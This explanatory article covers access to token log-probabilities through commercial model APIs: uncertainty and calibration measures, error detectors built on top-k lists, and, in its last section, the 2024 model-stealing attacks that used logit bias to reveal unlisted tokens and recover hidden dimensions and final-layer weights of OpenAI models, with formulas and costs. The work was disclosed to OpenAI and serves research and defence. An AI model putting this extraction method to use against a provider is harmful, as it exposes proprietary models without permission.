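# Access to token log-probabilities through commercial model APIs

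## What a token log-probability is and which uncertainty scores need it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and produces, a word or part of a word. A log-probability, or "logprob", is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities, and researchers compute many measures of a model's uncertainty from logprobs. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read all of these numbers. Most people reach the leading commercial models through an API (application programming interface), a service that receives text from a customer's program and sends text back. The company that runs the service decides which probabilities, if any, to return with the text. Customers can compute only the uncertainty scores whose inputs the service returns.

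### From text to probabilities

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, set out the last steps of a typical model. The network condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. It multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary (over 100,000 tokens for OpenAI's models). The result is one raw score per token, the logit: ℓ = Wh. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

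pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

The software then draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

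A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature T before the softmax. If a vocabulary had only two tokens and their logits differed by 2, their probabilities at T = 1 would be 88% and 12%. At T = 2 the difference would shrink to 1 and the probabilities would become 73% and 27%. As T approaches 0, the probability of drawing the most probable token approaches 100%. All the scores below assume T = 1, the distribution that the model produces.

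A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely tokens. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives an example from Google's API in which the model had to label the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot" as positive, negative or neutral. The token "Neutral" had a log-probability of -0.0214, "Positive" -4.8219 and "Negative" -5.6293. Exponentiating these values gives probabilities of 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%, which leaves about 1% for all other tokens.

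### Scoring a whole answer

Answers usually have more than one token, and there are several ways to combine the tokens' log-probabilities. To show how they differ, suppose a toy model with invented probabilities is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" The first token is "It" (0.6), "Canberra" (0.3) or "Sydney" (0.1), and the answer ends there if it is "Canberra" or "Sydney". After "It" comes "'s" (0.9) or "is" (0.1) and then, in either case, "Canberra" (0.8) or "Sydney" (0.2). Suppose the model produces the three tokens of "It's Canberra".

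The **sequence log-probability** is the sum of the logprobs of all tokens in the answer, each one conditional on the question x and the tokens before it:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The log-probability of "It's Canberra" is the sum of its token log-probabilities, -0.511 - 0.105 - 0.223 = -0.839, which corresponds to a probability of 0.432. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens gives the **per-token average**, -0.280. **Perplexity** is the exponential of minus that average, here 1.32. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty at each step.

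**Token entropy** takes in the tokens the model did not produce as well. At each position it is

H = -Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. The three positions of the toy answer have entropies of 0.898, 0.325 and 0.500. The first is the highest because the model could have opened in three ways, although two of the three lead mostly or entirely to Canberra.

Averaging the token log-probabilities adjusts for length, because their sum falls as an answer gets longer, whatever the answer says. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), an archived tutorial, prints the logprobs for a 14-token reply that consists of a short introduction, a blue heart emoji and the emoji's name. No token has a probability below 89%, yet the probability of the whole reply is 72.19%. The per-token average is -0.023, which corresponds to a perplexity of 1.02. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in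 *Semantic Uncertainty* that averaging assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but for trivia questions with short reference answers, a long reply may well indicate uncertainty that the average hides.

**Predictive entropy** is the average negative log-probability over every output the model could produce, so it describes the question rather than a single answer, unlike the scores above.

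PE(x) = -Σ P(y | x) log P(y | x), summed over all outputs y

The toy model has only six possible answers, and the sum over them is 1.39. For a real model, the sum has too many terms to compute. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, note that a vocabulary of K tokens allows K to the power L sequences of length L, and that each needs its own run of the network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token answers alone.

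Malinin and Gales give two ways to estimate the entropy of a model's answers from a sample of them, both divided by answer length. The first averages the negative sequence log-probability over the sampled answers, so it needs only the logprobs of the tokens the model produced. The second adds up the token entropies along each sampled answer and averages those sums, so it needs the whole distribution at every step. The two agree as the sample grows. With few samples, the second may be steadier because it includes every alternative token at each step. Kuhn and colleagues add that the first is noisy because rare sentences have very large negative logprobs, which dominate the average. A customer whose API returns only a short list of logprobs can use only the first estimate.

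### Wording and meaning

The toy model gave "It's Canberra" a probability of 0.432, "Canberra" 0.3 and "It is Canberra" 0.048. All three give the same answer, so the total probability of Canberra is 0.78. The remaining 0.22 is for Sydney. A user who read 0.432 as the model's confidence in Canberra would badly underestimate it, and the error would be in the user's interpretation rather than in the model.

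Kuhn and colleagues designed **semantic entropy** for this problem. They sample several answers, use a smaller model to group those that imply each other in the context of the question, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over groups. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94, but it drops to 0.33 when the two Paris answers count as one. In the toy model, it drops from 1.39 to 0.53.

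### P(True)

Another way to avoid the problem of wording is to turn any answer into a one-token question. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) let a model answer a question, then show it the question and proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score, **P(True)**, is the probability the model assigns to the "True" option as its next token. If the toy model put 0.70 on "True" and 0.20 on "False", P(True) would be 0.70, or 0.78 after rescaling the two options to add up to 1. The length and phrasing of the original answer are not part of this calculation, though they can still influence the model's judgement. The method requires one extra call per answer.

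How well P(True) works depends on the prompt. In tests of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 0.5 for typical answers when the prompt had no worked examples. With examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before the question also helped, mostly on tasks with short answers. For the largest models, answers with P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than answers in general.

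With a chat model, this score can depend on whether the proposed answer appears in the model's turn or the user's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

### What each level of access allows

Full access gives the user the whole next-token distribution at every step. Partial access gives some of its log-probabilities, typically those of each generated token and of the k most probable tokens at that position, known as the top-k list. Text-only access gives only the generated text. Finlayson and colleagues observe that most APIs do not return full distributions, probably because they are large and expensive to send, and perhaps also to prevent abuse. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods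 for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes many mainstream models as available only through APIs that hide the logits altogether.

Research papers use other names, and use them inconsistently. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, divide methods into black-box (text only), gray-box (some extra signals, such as token probabilities) and white-box (the model's internals). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) has only two classes and counts token probabilities as white-box, as does *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for measuring uncertainty. The labels can mislead. Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as black-box, although by their own description it uses the probabilities of "True" and "False", and *UQLM* lists it among the scores that work only where an API exposes token probabilities.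 With text alone, a user can only ask the P(True) question many times and count the replies.

A fourth capability, independent of these levels, is scoring text that the user supplies. The API runs the model over the text and returns a logprob for each token in it. An API that returns logprobs only for the model's own output gives no direct way to find the probability of another answer, because that answer may differ from the output at the first token. Researchers use supplied-text scoring to compare fixed answer options or to test how well a model predicts a standard body of text. Fewer APIs offer it than offer top-k lists. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, lists only two providers that support it, vLLM (software for running open models) and SageMaker (only when it runs vLLM). Inspect can score the full text or only its last tokens,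 for example "Paris" in "The capital of France is Paris".

The table assumes that partial access includes the logprob of every token produced.

| Score | Full access | Partial access | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, per-token average and perplexity of a generated answer | Exact | Exact | Rough, for very short answers, by counting how often the same wording recurs |
| Token entropy | Exact | Approximate, because the list leaves out all tokens beyond the top k | Not at all, except roughly for the first token |
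| Predictive entropy | Approximate, by either sampling estimate | Approximate, by the noisier estimate | Rough, for very short answers |
| Semantic entropy | Approximate, by sampling | Approximate, by sampling | Approximate, from the share of samples with each meaning |
| P(True) | Exact | Exact if the "True" option is in the top-k list | Approximate, by asking repeatedly |
| Log-probability of a supplied text | Exact | Exact if the API scores supplied text; otherwise generally unavailable | Not at all |

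Some methods need the network's hidden states or attention weights, which even full access to log-probabilities doesn't provide. To use these methods, researchers have to run the model themselves. Kang and colleagues could test such methods on the open model LLaMA-3 8B but not on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

### Calibration and AUROC

Two yardsticks tell whether an uncertainty score is any good, and they measure different things.

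Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives ten answers 80% confidence each is calibrated at that level if eight are right, and overconfident by 20 points if six are. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For the older GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

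AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in three of the four correct-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

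A confidence score can have a good AUROC but poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving a set of calibrated scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but makes every score too low. A model that reports 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. Sending the most doubtful tenth of answers to a human requires a good AUROC, while deciding whether a 5% risk of error is acceptable requires calibration.

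In a comparison by Kang and colleagues, neither semantic entropy nor P(True) was better in every test. On 1,000 trivia questions, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.813 for GPT-4o-mini and P(True) reached 0.772. For LLaMA-3 8B, the figures were 0.799 and 0.727. On 1,000 school mathematics problems, P(True) did better for GPT-4o-mini, with 0.833 against 0.735 for semantic entropy. All of these values are well above chance (0.5) but far from perfect (1.0).

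### A likely wording is not a true one

A log-probability measures how likely a wording is, given the text before it. In the emoji example from OpenAI's tutorial, the colon and line break before the emoji lower the reply's probability more than anything else in it, though they have no bearing on whether the reply is right. OpenAI also asks a model whether an article about Ada Lovelace contains enough information to answer a question that the article covers only in part. The model answers "True" with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI comments that this probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

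Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a well-calibrated model, which has learned the statistics of its training text well, will still produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text.

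The probabilities of a pretrained or "base" model tend to track accuracy. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Pretraining penalises a model by minus the log-probability of the correct text. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the penalty, and training should find this easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. They tested this in over 650 experiments on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 answers per question and measuring confidence as the share of answers with the most common meaning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but they were underconfident on mathematics problems when they reasoned step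 by step before answering.

Companies mostly sell models that have gone through further training, but many of these models were overconfident in the same experiments. For Mistral-7B, the base model and a version that had only learned to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) were better calibrated than a version with a further round of training on preferences between pairs of answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites "preference collapse" as one explanation, in which optimising for what people prefer concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that may also be correct.

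The damage from post-training depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took Qwen3-4B, a small open model that had already been through reinforcement learning (training by reward), and trained copies of it in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an average AUROC of 0.879 and an ECE of 0.034. More reinforcement learning was worse on both measures, at 0.809 and 0.135. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports a more severe case, in which a Qwen model could give its incorrect reasoning higher confidence than its correct reasoning.

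A customer with only API access can't retrain a model but may be able to rescale its probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked very poorly calibrated, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. For a question with fixed options, a customer can apply the same correction if the API returns the logprobs of all the options. The customer divides each logprob by 2.5, exponentiates, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which turns a split of 97% to 3% into 80% to 20%. Finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers, and Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways this kind of adjustment can't fix.

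## OpenAI's top-k lists and what a truncated distribution can tell

OpenAI has changed how many log-probabilities (logprobs) its customers can see several times. Its first commercial API, launched in 2020, continued whatever text a customer sent and could return logprobs for the most likely tokens at each position. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling chat models through a separate service, the Chat Completions API, which at first returned text without logprobs. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company added two settings to the chat service on 15 December 2023. One turns logprobs on, and the other sets k, the length of the top-k list. Customers could then request a list of at most five tokens.

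In early March 2024 the maximum list length rose to 20. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for this. The date comes from a user on its developer forum, who put the change at about 4 March in the thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* The same user noticed that logit bias, a setting that adds a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens, no longer removed tokens from the list. The documentation still gives 20 as the maximum for models that return logprobs.

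### What a response contains

According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat service, a customer can request the 0 to 20 most likely tokens at each position in the answer. The response lists these tokens with their logprobs, and also gives the logprob of each token in the answer itself. The list can be shorter than requested. Each entry also includes the token's bytes, because some characters take several tokens. The response has no logprobs for the prompt, so the service cannot score text that the customer supplies.

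The logprob of a generated token is a real value only if the token was among the 20 most likely. Otherwise the field contains -9999.0, a placeholder for "very unlikely". A program that adds this number to the others gets a sequence log-probability of about -10,000, which wrongly makes the answer look almost impossible. The program should replace each placeholder with an upper limit. The token's probability can't exceed that of the last token on a full list of 20, or the combined probability of all unlisted tokens.

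How often a placeholder appears depends on how much probability the list leaves out. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) found in *HALT* that the top 20 tokens hold between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 language models. If OpenAI's models are similar, an answer sampled at a temperature of 1 would contain between 0.3 and 5 placeholders per hundred tokens. Lower temperatures would produce fewer.

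The temperature setting doesn't normally change the returned logprobs. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's API, like vLLM, typically computes them from the raw logits, whatever temperature it uses to draw the tokens. A customer who samples at T = 0.2 therefore still receives the probabilities for T = 1. This is convenient for scoring a single answer, but to estimate predictive entropy the customer has to sample at T = 1, because answers drawn at T = 0.2 are mostly the most probable ones and averaging over them gives too low an estimate.

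A user in another forum thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, claims, without giving measurements, that OpenAI also leaves out special tokens, such as the one that starts a call to an outside function, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If this is true and a function call had a 30% chance, the list would not show it, and a token with a real probability of 35% would appear to have 50%. The ratio between the probabilities of any two listed tokens would still be correct.

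### How much entropy the list leaves out

Token entropy depends on the whole distribution, so a top-k list can't give its exact value. It does give a range. Let p₁ … pₖ be the listed probabilities, m their sum, and r = 1 - m the remainder, which belongs to the V - k unlisted tokens in a vocabulary of V. The listed tokens contribute

H_list = -Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, summed over the k listed tokens

The unlisted tokens add the least entropy when as few of them as possible share the remaining probability r. None can be more likely than the k-th token, or it would be on the list, so the minimum has as many tokens as will fit with probability pₖ and one more with whatever is left. A simpler bound, r ln(1/pₖ), is at most slightly lower. It holds because every unlisted token has a logprob of ln pₖ or less.

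They add the most when they all share the remainder equally. Each then has probability r/(V - k), and together they add r ln((V - k)/r). The true entropy H therefore satisfies

H_list + r ln(1/pₖ) ≤ H ≤ H_list + r ln((V - k)/r)

A top-five list that covers 90% of the probability can still leave the entropy of the full distribution uncertain by a factor of almost two. For example, if the listed tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, they contribute 1.03 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural) and leave 0.10 for the rest of the vocabulary. No unlisted token can have a probability above 0.03, so the entropy is lowest when three more tokens have 0.03 and one has 0.01, which adds 0.36 nats for a total of 1.39. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the entropy is highest when the other 199,995 share the remainder equally, which adds 0.10 × ln(199,995/0.10)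 = 1.45 nats for a total of 2.48.

Researchers usually compute a single entropy estimate from the list. Moslonka and colleagues ignore the remainder, which gives 1.03 in this example. Shapiro and colleagues rescale the listed probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 1.04. Both are below 1.39, the smallest value the true entropy could have. Neither method can give a number above the true entropy, so both tend to make the model look more certain than it is.

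Moslonka and colleagues point out that the upper bound is much tighter for a system that samples only from a fixed number of top tokens. With their cutoff of 50, the remaining probability in the example could be spread over only 45 tokens, and the bound would fall from 2.48 to 1.64. OpenAI's chat service has no setting for such a cutoff, so its customers can rely only on the looser bound.

A longer list narrows the range. The table shows the share of probability that the top k tokens held in the 12 models Shapiro and colleagues measured. The last column applies the upper bound to those shares, again for a vocabulary of 200,000.

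| k | Probability in the list | Most that the unlisted tokens can add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 4.6–5.6 nats |
| 5 | 88–98% | 0.3–1.7 nats |
| 10 | 93–99% | 0.2–1.0 nats |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.05–0.8 nats |

By these figures, OpenAI's move from five tokens to 20 cut the largest possible error by more than half. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that entropy computed from 20 tokens closely approximates the full value. That is right for a model whose top 20 tokens hold 99.7% of the probability, but the bound alone does not establish it for a model whose top 20 hold 95%, because the missing part of the entropy could be as large as 0.8 nats.

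The remainder also varies greatly from one position to the next. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model. At half of the positions, the tokens outside the top ten together had less than 0.01% of the probability, which is too little to matter. The range is wide where the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and someone looking for errors will be most interested in those positions.

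### What stays exact and what fails

The sequence log-probability of the model's answer doesn't depend on k, and neither do the per-token average and perplexity. All three are exact if the response contains no placeholders, apart from small differences between repeated requests.

The ratio between the probabilities of two listed tokens is exact too, and a customer can convert it to another temperature by dividing the difference between their logprobs by T. In the example above, the first token is four times as likely as the second at T = 1 and twice as likely at T = 2. The customer can't convert the probabilities themselves, because that requires the logits of all the unlisted tokens.

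The probability of an answer the model did not produce is harder to get. A customer who wants the model to choose between fixed options may need the probability of every option, but OpenAI's API has no setting for requesting the logprob of a particular token. If an option is missing from the list, the customer knows only that it is no more likely than the last token listed, which in the example means a probability of at most 0.03. That may be enough to rule the option out, but not for calculations that need every option's logprob, such as raising the temperature to correct an overconfident model.

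Options longer than one token cause a different problem. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a user asked a model to pick one of ten document types at random. The list the user printed had six tokens, led by "article" at 67.7% and "blog" at 32.0%. Four of the ten types were not on it. "Whitepaper" appeared only as its first token, "white", at 0.018%, which is the combined probability of all answers that begin with "white". To get the probability of "whitepaper", the user would have to multiply that figure by the probability of the rest of the word after "white", which the API returns only when the model samples "white".

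A single option can also appear under several tokens. "Sports" with a space before it, "Sports" without one, and lower-case "sports" are all different tokens. Adding up the probabilities of the listed variants gives a minimum for the option's probability, and adding the remainder r gives a maximum. If two spellings of "Sports" have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30 and the remainder is 0.02, the option's probability is between 0.80 and 0.82, as long as no other listed token is the beginning of another spelling. It is simpler to label the options A, B, C and so on and tell the model to reply with only the letter, so that each option is a single token.

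### Detecting errors from the lists alone

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether top-k log-probabilities can show which answers are wrong. The simplest detector averages the truncated entropy over all tokens of an answer. Moslonka and colleagues call this average the entropy production rate, and they computed it with k = 15 for four open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. Another language model labeled the answers right or wrong, and its labels matched those of human annotators on 95.7% of the 1,333 answers checked.

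They also trained a weighted version. For each rank on the list, from the most likely token to the fifteenth, it records the average and the maximum of -p log₂ p over the answer. A logistic regression then finds the weights for these 30 numbers that best predict the labels on a set of trivia questions. They included the maximums because high uncertainty at a single token can be a sign of an error in an otherwise confident answer.

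The table gives the range of AUROCs over the four models. The last column is for SelfCheckGPT, which needs no logprobs and compares an answer with ten other answers to the same question.

| Task | Unweighted | Weighted | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.746–0.814 | 0.820–0.858 | 0.701–0.811 |
| Other factual questions (WebQuestions) | 0.625–0.682 | 0.648–0.732 | 0.593–0.662 |
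| Questions about a financial report, with or without the relevant pages | 0.731–0.910 | 0.818–0.936 | 0.642–0.797 |

In all three rows, the weights came from the trivia questions. Averaged over the four models, the weighted score beat the unweighted one by 0.07 on the trivia questions and 0.04 on the other factual questions. The high scores in the last row are for an easier task. The detector had to tell whether the model had seen the relevant pages, rather than whether its answer was right, and the test used only 50 questions, all about one report.

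Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis*, trained a small neural network, LOS-Net, instead of choosing a formula. For each token of the answer, the network receives the top k probabilities in descending order, plus the probability and rank of the token the model produced. They trained it on 10,000 labelled answers per dataset. On three datasets and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.95.

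These results are for k = 1,000, which is 50 times OpenAI's maximum. But performance fell only a little when Bar-Shalom and colleagues gradually shortened the lists to ten tokens. They also trained versions that received only the probability and rank of the produced token. On questions that require combining several facts, the better of these versions scored 0.697 for Mistral-7B and 0.667 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.729 and 0.726 for the full network. The alternatives on the list therefore carry some extra information, at least for a network trained on thousands of labelled answers.

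When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied LOS-Net to a new model or dataset without further training, it did no better than simple averages of the token probabilities. It usually beat them after brief additional training on labelled answers from the new model or dataset. A customer using such a network would probably have to collect these labels for each model and type of question.

Shapiro and colleagues' detector, HALT, takes the top 20 logprobs at each position as a time series. A network with about 5 million parameters processes the series in both directions, so it can respond to the order in which uncertainty rises and falls. They trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task, from summaries to mathematics and code. Its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for predicting errors from response length, so the detector was not just picking out long answers.

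Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT with several list lengths and compared them by macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The score was 0.593 with one token per position, 0.635 with five, 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with 20, so most of the benefit came from the first ten tokens. Moslonka and colleagues also found little improvement beyond eight to ten tokens. The order of the tokens mattered more than the length of the list, since models that received only summary statistics for the whole response reached 0.430 at best. Shapiro and colleagues also rebuilt LOS-Net for lists of 20, and this version reached 0.613.

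HALT's AUROC of 0.72 may not apply to closed models. Shapiro and colleagues took labelled responses from older datasets and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B as supplied text to get the logprobs, which OpenAI's chat service can't do. The score therefore measures how well one open model's probabilities identify errors in text it didn't write. A closed model's top-k lists for its own answers could be more or less informative.

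### Results on OpenAI's own models

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, did test closed models. They requested lists of 20 tokens from GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1, and also ran six open models. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight datasets. Their Calibrated Entropy Score combines the mean and the maximum of the token entropies in an answer:

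CES = √(F(mean) × F(maximum))

F(x) is the share of tokens in a reference set that have an entropy of x or less. If an answer's mean entropy is higher than that of 80% of the reference tokens and its maximum entropy is higher than that of 99% of them, the score is √(0.80 × 0.99) = 0.89. The reference tokens can come from correct answers only, or from all answers without labels. The unlabelled version did at least as well.

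The median AUROC on the four OpenAI models was 0.669, which is better than chance but leaves many errors undetected. Over all ten models the median was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for perplexity, which uses only the logprobs of the tokens the model produced. Villani and colleagues also found that this formula ranked best of 44 variants on the same data, so a lead of 0.001 is not good evidence that the alternative tokens on the list help.

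They did find that right and wrong answers differ in more than average entropy. After they removed the difference in means, the two distributions of token entropies still differed significantly in all 80 combinations of model and dataset. But with thousands of tokens in each comparison, even a small difference is statistically significant. Before that adjustment, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was typically only 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A customer who has no labelled answers can get nearly the same result from perplexity, without a top-k list.

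For GPT-4o-mini, perplexity had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all eight datasets, although semantic entropy required ten sampled answers per question. On trivia questions, perplexity scored 0.622 and semantic entropy 0.555. Yet Kang and colleagues had reported 0.813 for semantic entropy with the same model, also on trivia questions. The two studies used different prompts, questions and ways of judging answers, and the size of the gap suggests that these choices can matter more than the choice of score. Comparing AUROCs from different studies is therefore a poor way to rank detectors.

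No score of this kind can detect an error that the model makes with full confidence, as Moslonka et al. and Villani et al. both acknowledge. If a model has learned a false fact from its training data, its token entropies can be as low as for a true one, and a longer top-k list would not help.

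## The 2024 model-stealing attacks and the restrictions that followed

OpenAI stopped logit bias from changing its top-k lists in March 2024, after researchers had combined the two features to learn how closed models are built. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, measured the internal size of five OpenAI models and copied the last layer of at least two. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and argued that companies might do better to leave it unfixed, because it lets customers check which model they are paying for.

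### Why log-probabilities reveal parameters

The matrix W in the formula ℓ = Wh turns a list of d numbers into one logit per token. The hidden dimension, d, is far smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary independently of each other. The open model LLaMA 7B, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits.

Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2, and W turns the two numbers in h, a and b, into the logits a, b, a + b and a - b. Someone who saw only the logits for many prompts would notice that the third is always the sum of the first two and the fourth their difference. Two numbers determine all four logits, so the hidden dimension must be 2.

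The same reasoning works for a real model. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are the logits for n different prompts, and let H contain the n hidden vectors that produced them. Then

Q = WH, so rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank is the number of columns that are not linear combinations of earlier columns. It normally grows with each new prompt until it reaches d, then stops.

APIs return logprobs rather than logits, but this makes little difference. A logprob is a logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, which is the same for every token, so subtracting one token's logprob from all the others leaves only differences between logits. In the toy model, the differences from the first token are b - a, b and -b, which still depend on only two numbers.

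Rounding errors keep real outputs from being exact combinations of each other, so researchers use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions and measures the size of each. The sizes drop sharply after the d-th direction, where d is the model's hidden dimension. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models, their estimate was off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, and further analysis indicated that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

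The decomposition also recovers W up to an unknown d × d matrix G, giving WG. Different values of W and h can produce the same logits. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every number in h would leave all logits unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity makes it impossible to recover W exactly from a typical model's logits.

### How logit bias brought unlisted tokens into view

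To find d, a researcher needs the logprobs of more than d tokens for each prompt, and OpenAI's lists had only five. Logit bias made up the difference. Before March 2024, OpenAI added the bias first and computed the returned logprobs afterwards, so a large bias could push any token onto the list. The customer could then remove the effect of the bias with an identity that Finlayson and colleagues derive:

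log pᵢ = log p′ᵢ - b - log p′ᵣ + log pᵣ

Here i is the token that received a bias of b, and r is a reference token without a bias, usually the most likely one. p′ᵢ and p′ᵣ are their probabilities returned with the bias in place. The bias changes the softmax denominator, but both tokens share it, so the change cancels when one logprob is subtracted from the other.

For example, suppose the most likely token, used as the reference, has a probability of 0.90 (a logprob of -0.105) and an unlisted token has a logprob of -12. A bias of 12 would raise the unlisted token's probability to 0.50 and lower the reference token's to 0.45. The API would return logprobs of -0.693 and -0.799. The identity then gives the unlisted token's original logprob as -0.693 - 12 + 0.799 - 0.105, which rounds to -12.

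The reference token took one of the five places on the list, so each request revealed log-probabilities for four new tokens. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that a full output for a vocabulary of 100,000 took 25,000 requests, and that collecting enough outputs to describe the last layer of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $500. OpenAI's API also returned slightly different numbers for identical requests, and allowing for this raised their estimates to 133,000 requests per output and about $2,700. Finding only the hidden dimension, d, cost less because it required log-probabilities for only slightly more than d tokens per prompt.

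### What Carlini and colleagues recovered

Carlini and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, got OpenAI's permission before testing its models. OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions they found were exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Error in the recovered layer | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
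| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | Not reported | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | Not reported | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | Not reported | $8,000 (estimate) |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered numbers and the real ones, using the best-fitting matrix G. For comparison, randomly initialised layers differed from the real ones by about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

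At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues did not publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models. They published the dimensions of the other three models because OpenAI had already retired them. They also deleted the data they had collected. Their account of the full attack is inconsistent. In the main text, they write that copying the whole layer worked for all five models, but in the notes to the results, they write that they carried out this part of the attack only on ada and babbage, to protect the weights of the other three. Only the results for ada and babbage are therefore clear evidence that the full attack worked on a commercial model.

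### An estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo

Finlayson and colleagues did publish an estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 outputs from a slightly later version of the model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125. The singular values dropped sharply between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which would normally indicate a dimension in that range. But they estimated 4,096, because companies traditionally choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the measured dimension too large. If 504 of the outputs had been corrupted, a model with a dimension of 4,096 would have appeared to have one of 4,600.

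The 4,096 is therefore a guess based on the convention that dimensions are powers of two. The convention is weak, since babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536 and some LLaMA models have dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656. Carlini and colleagues have not published their confirmed figures, which could have helped settle the question.

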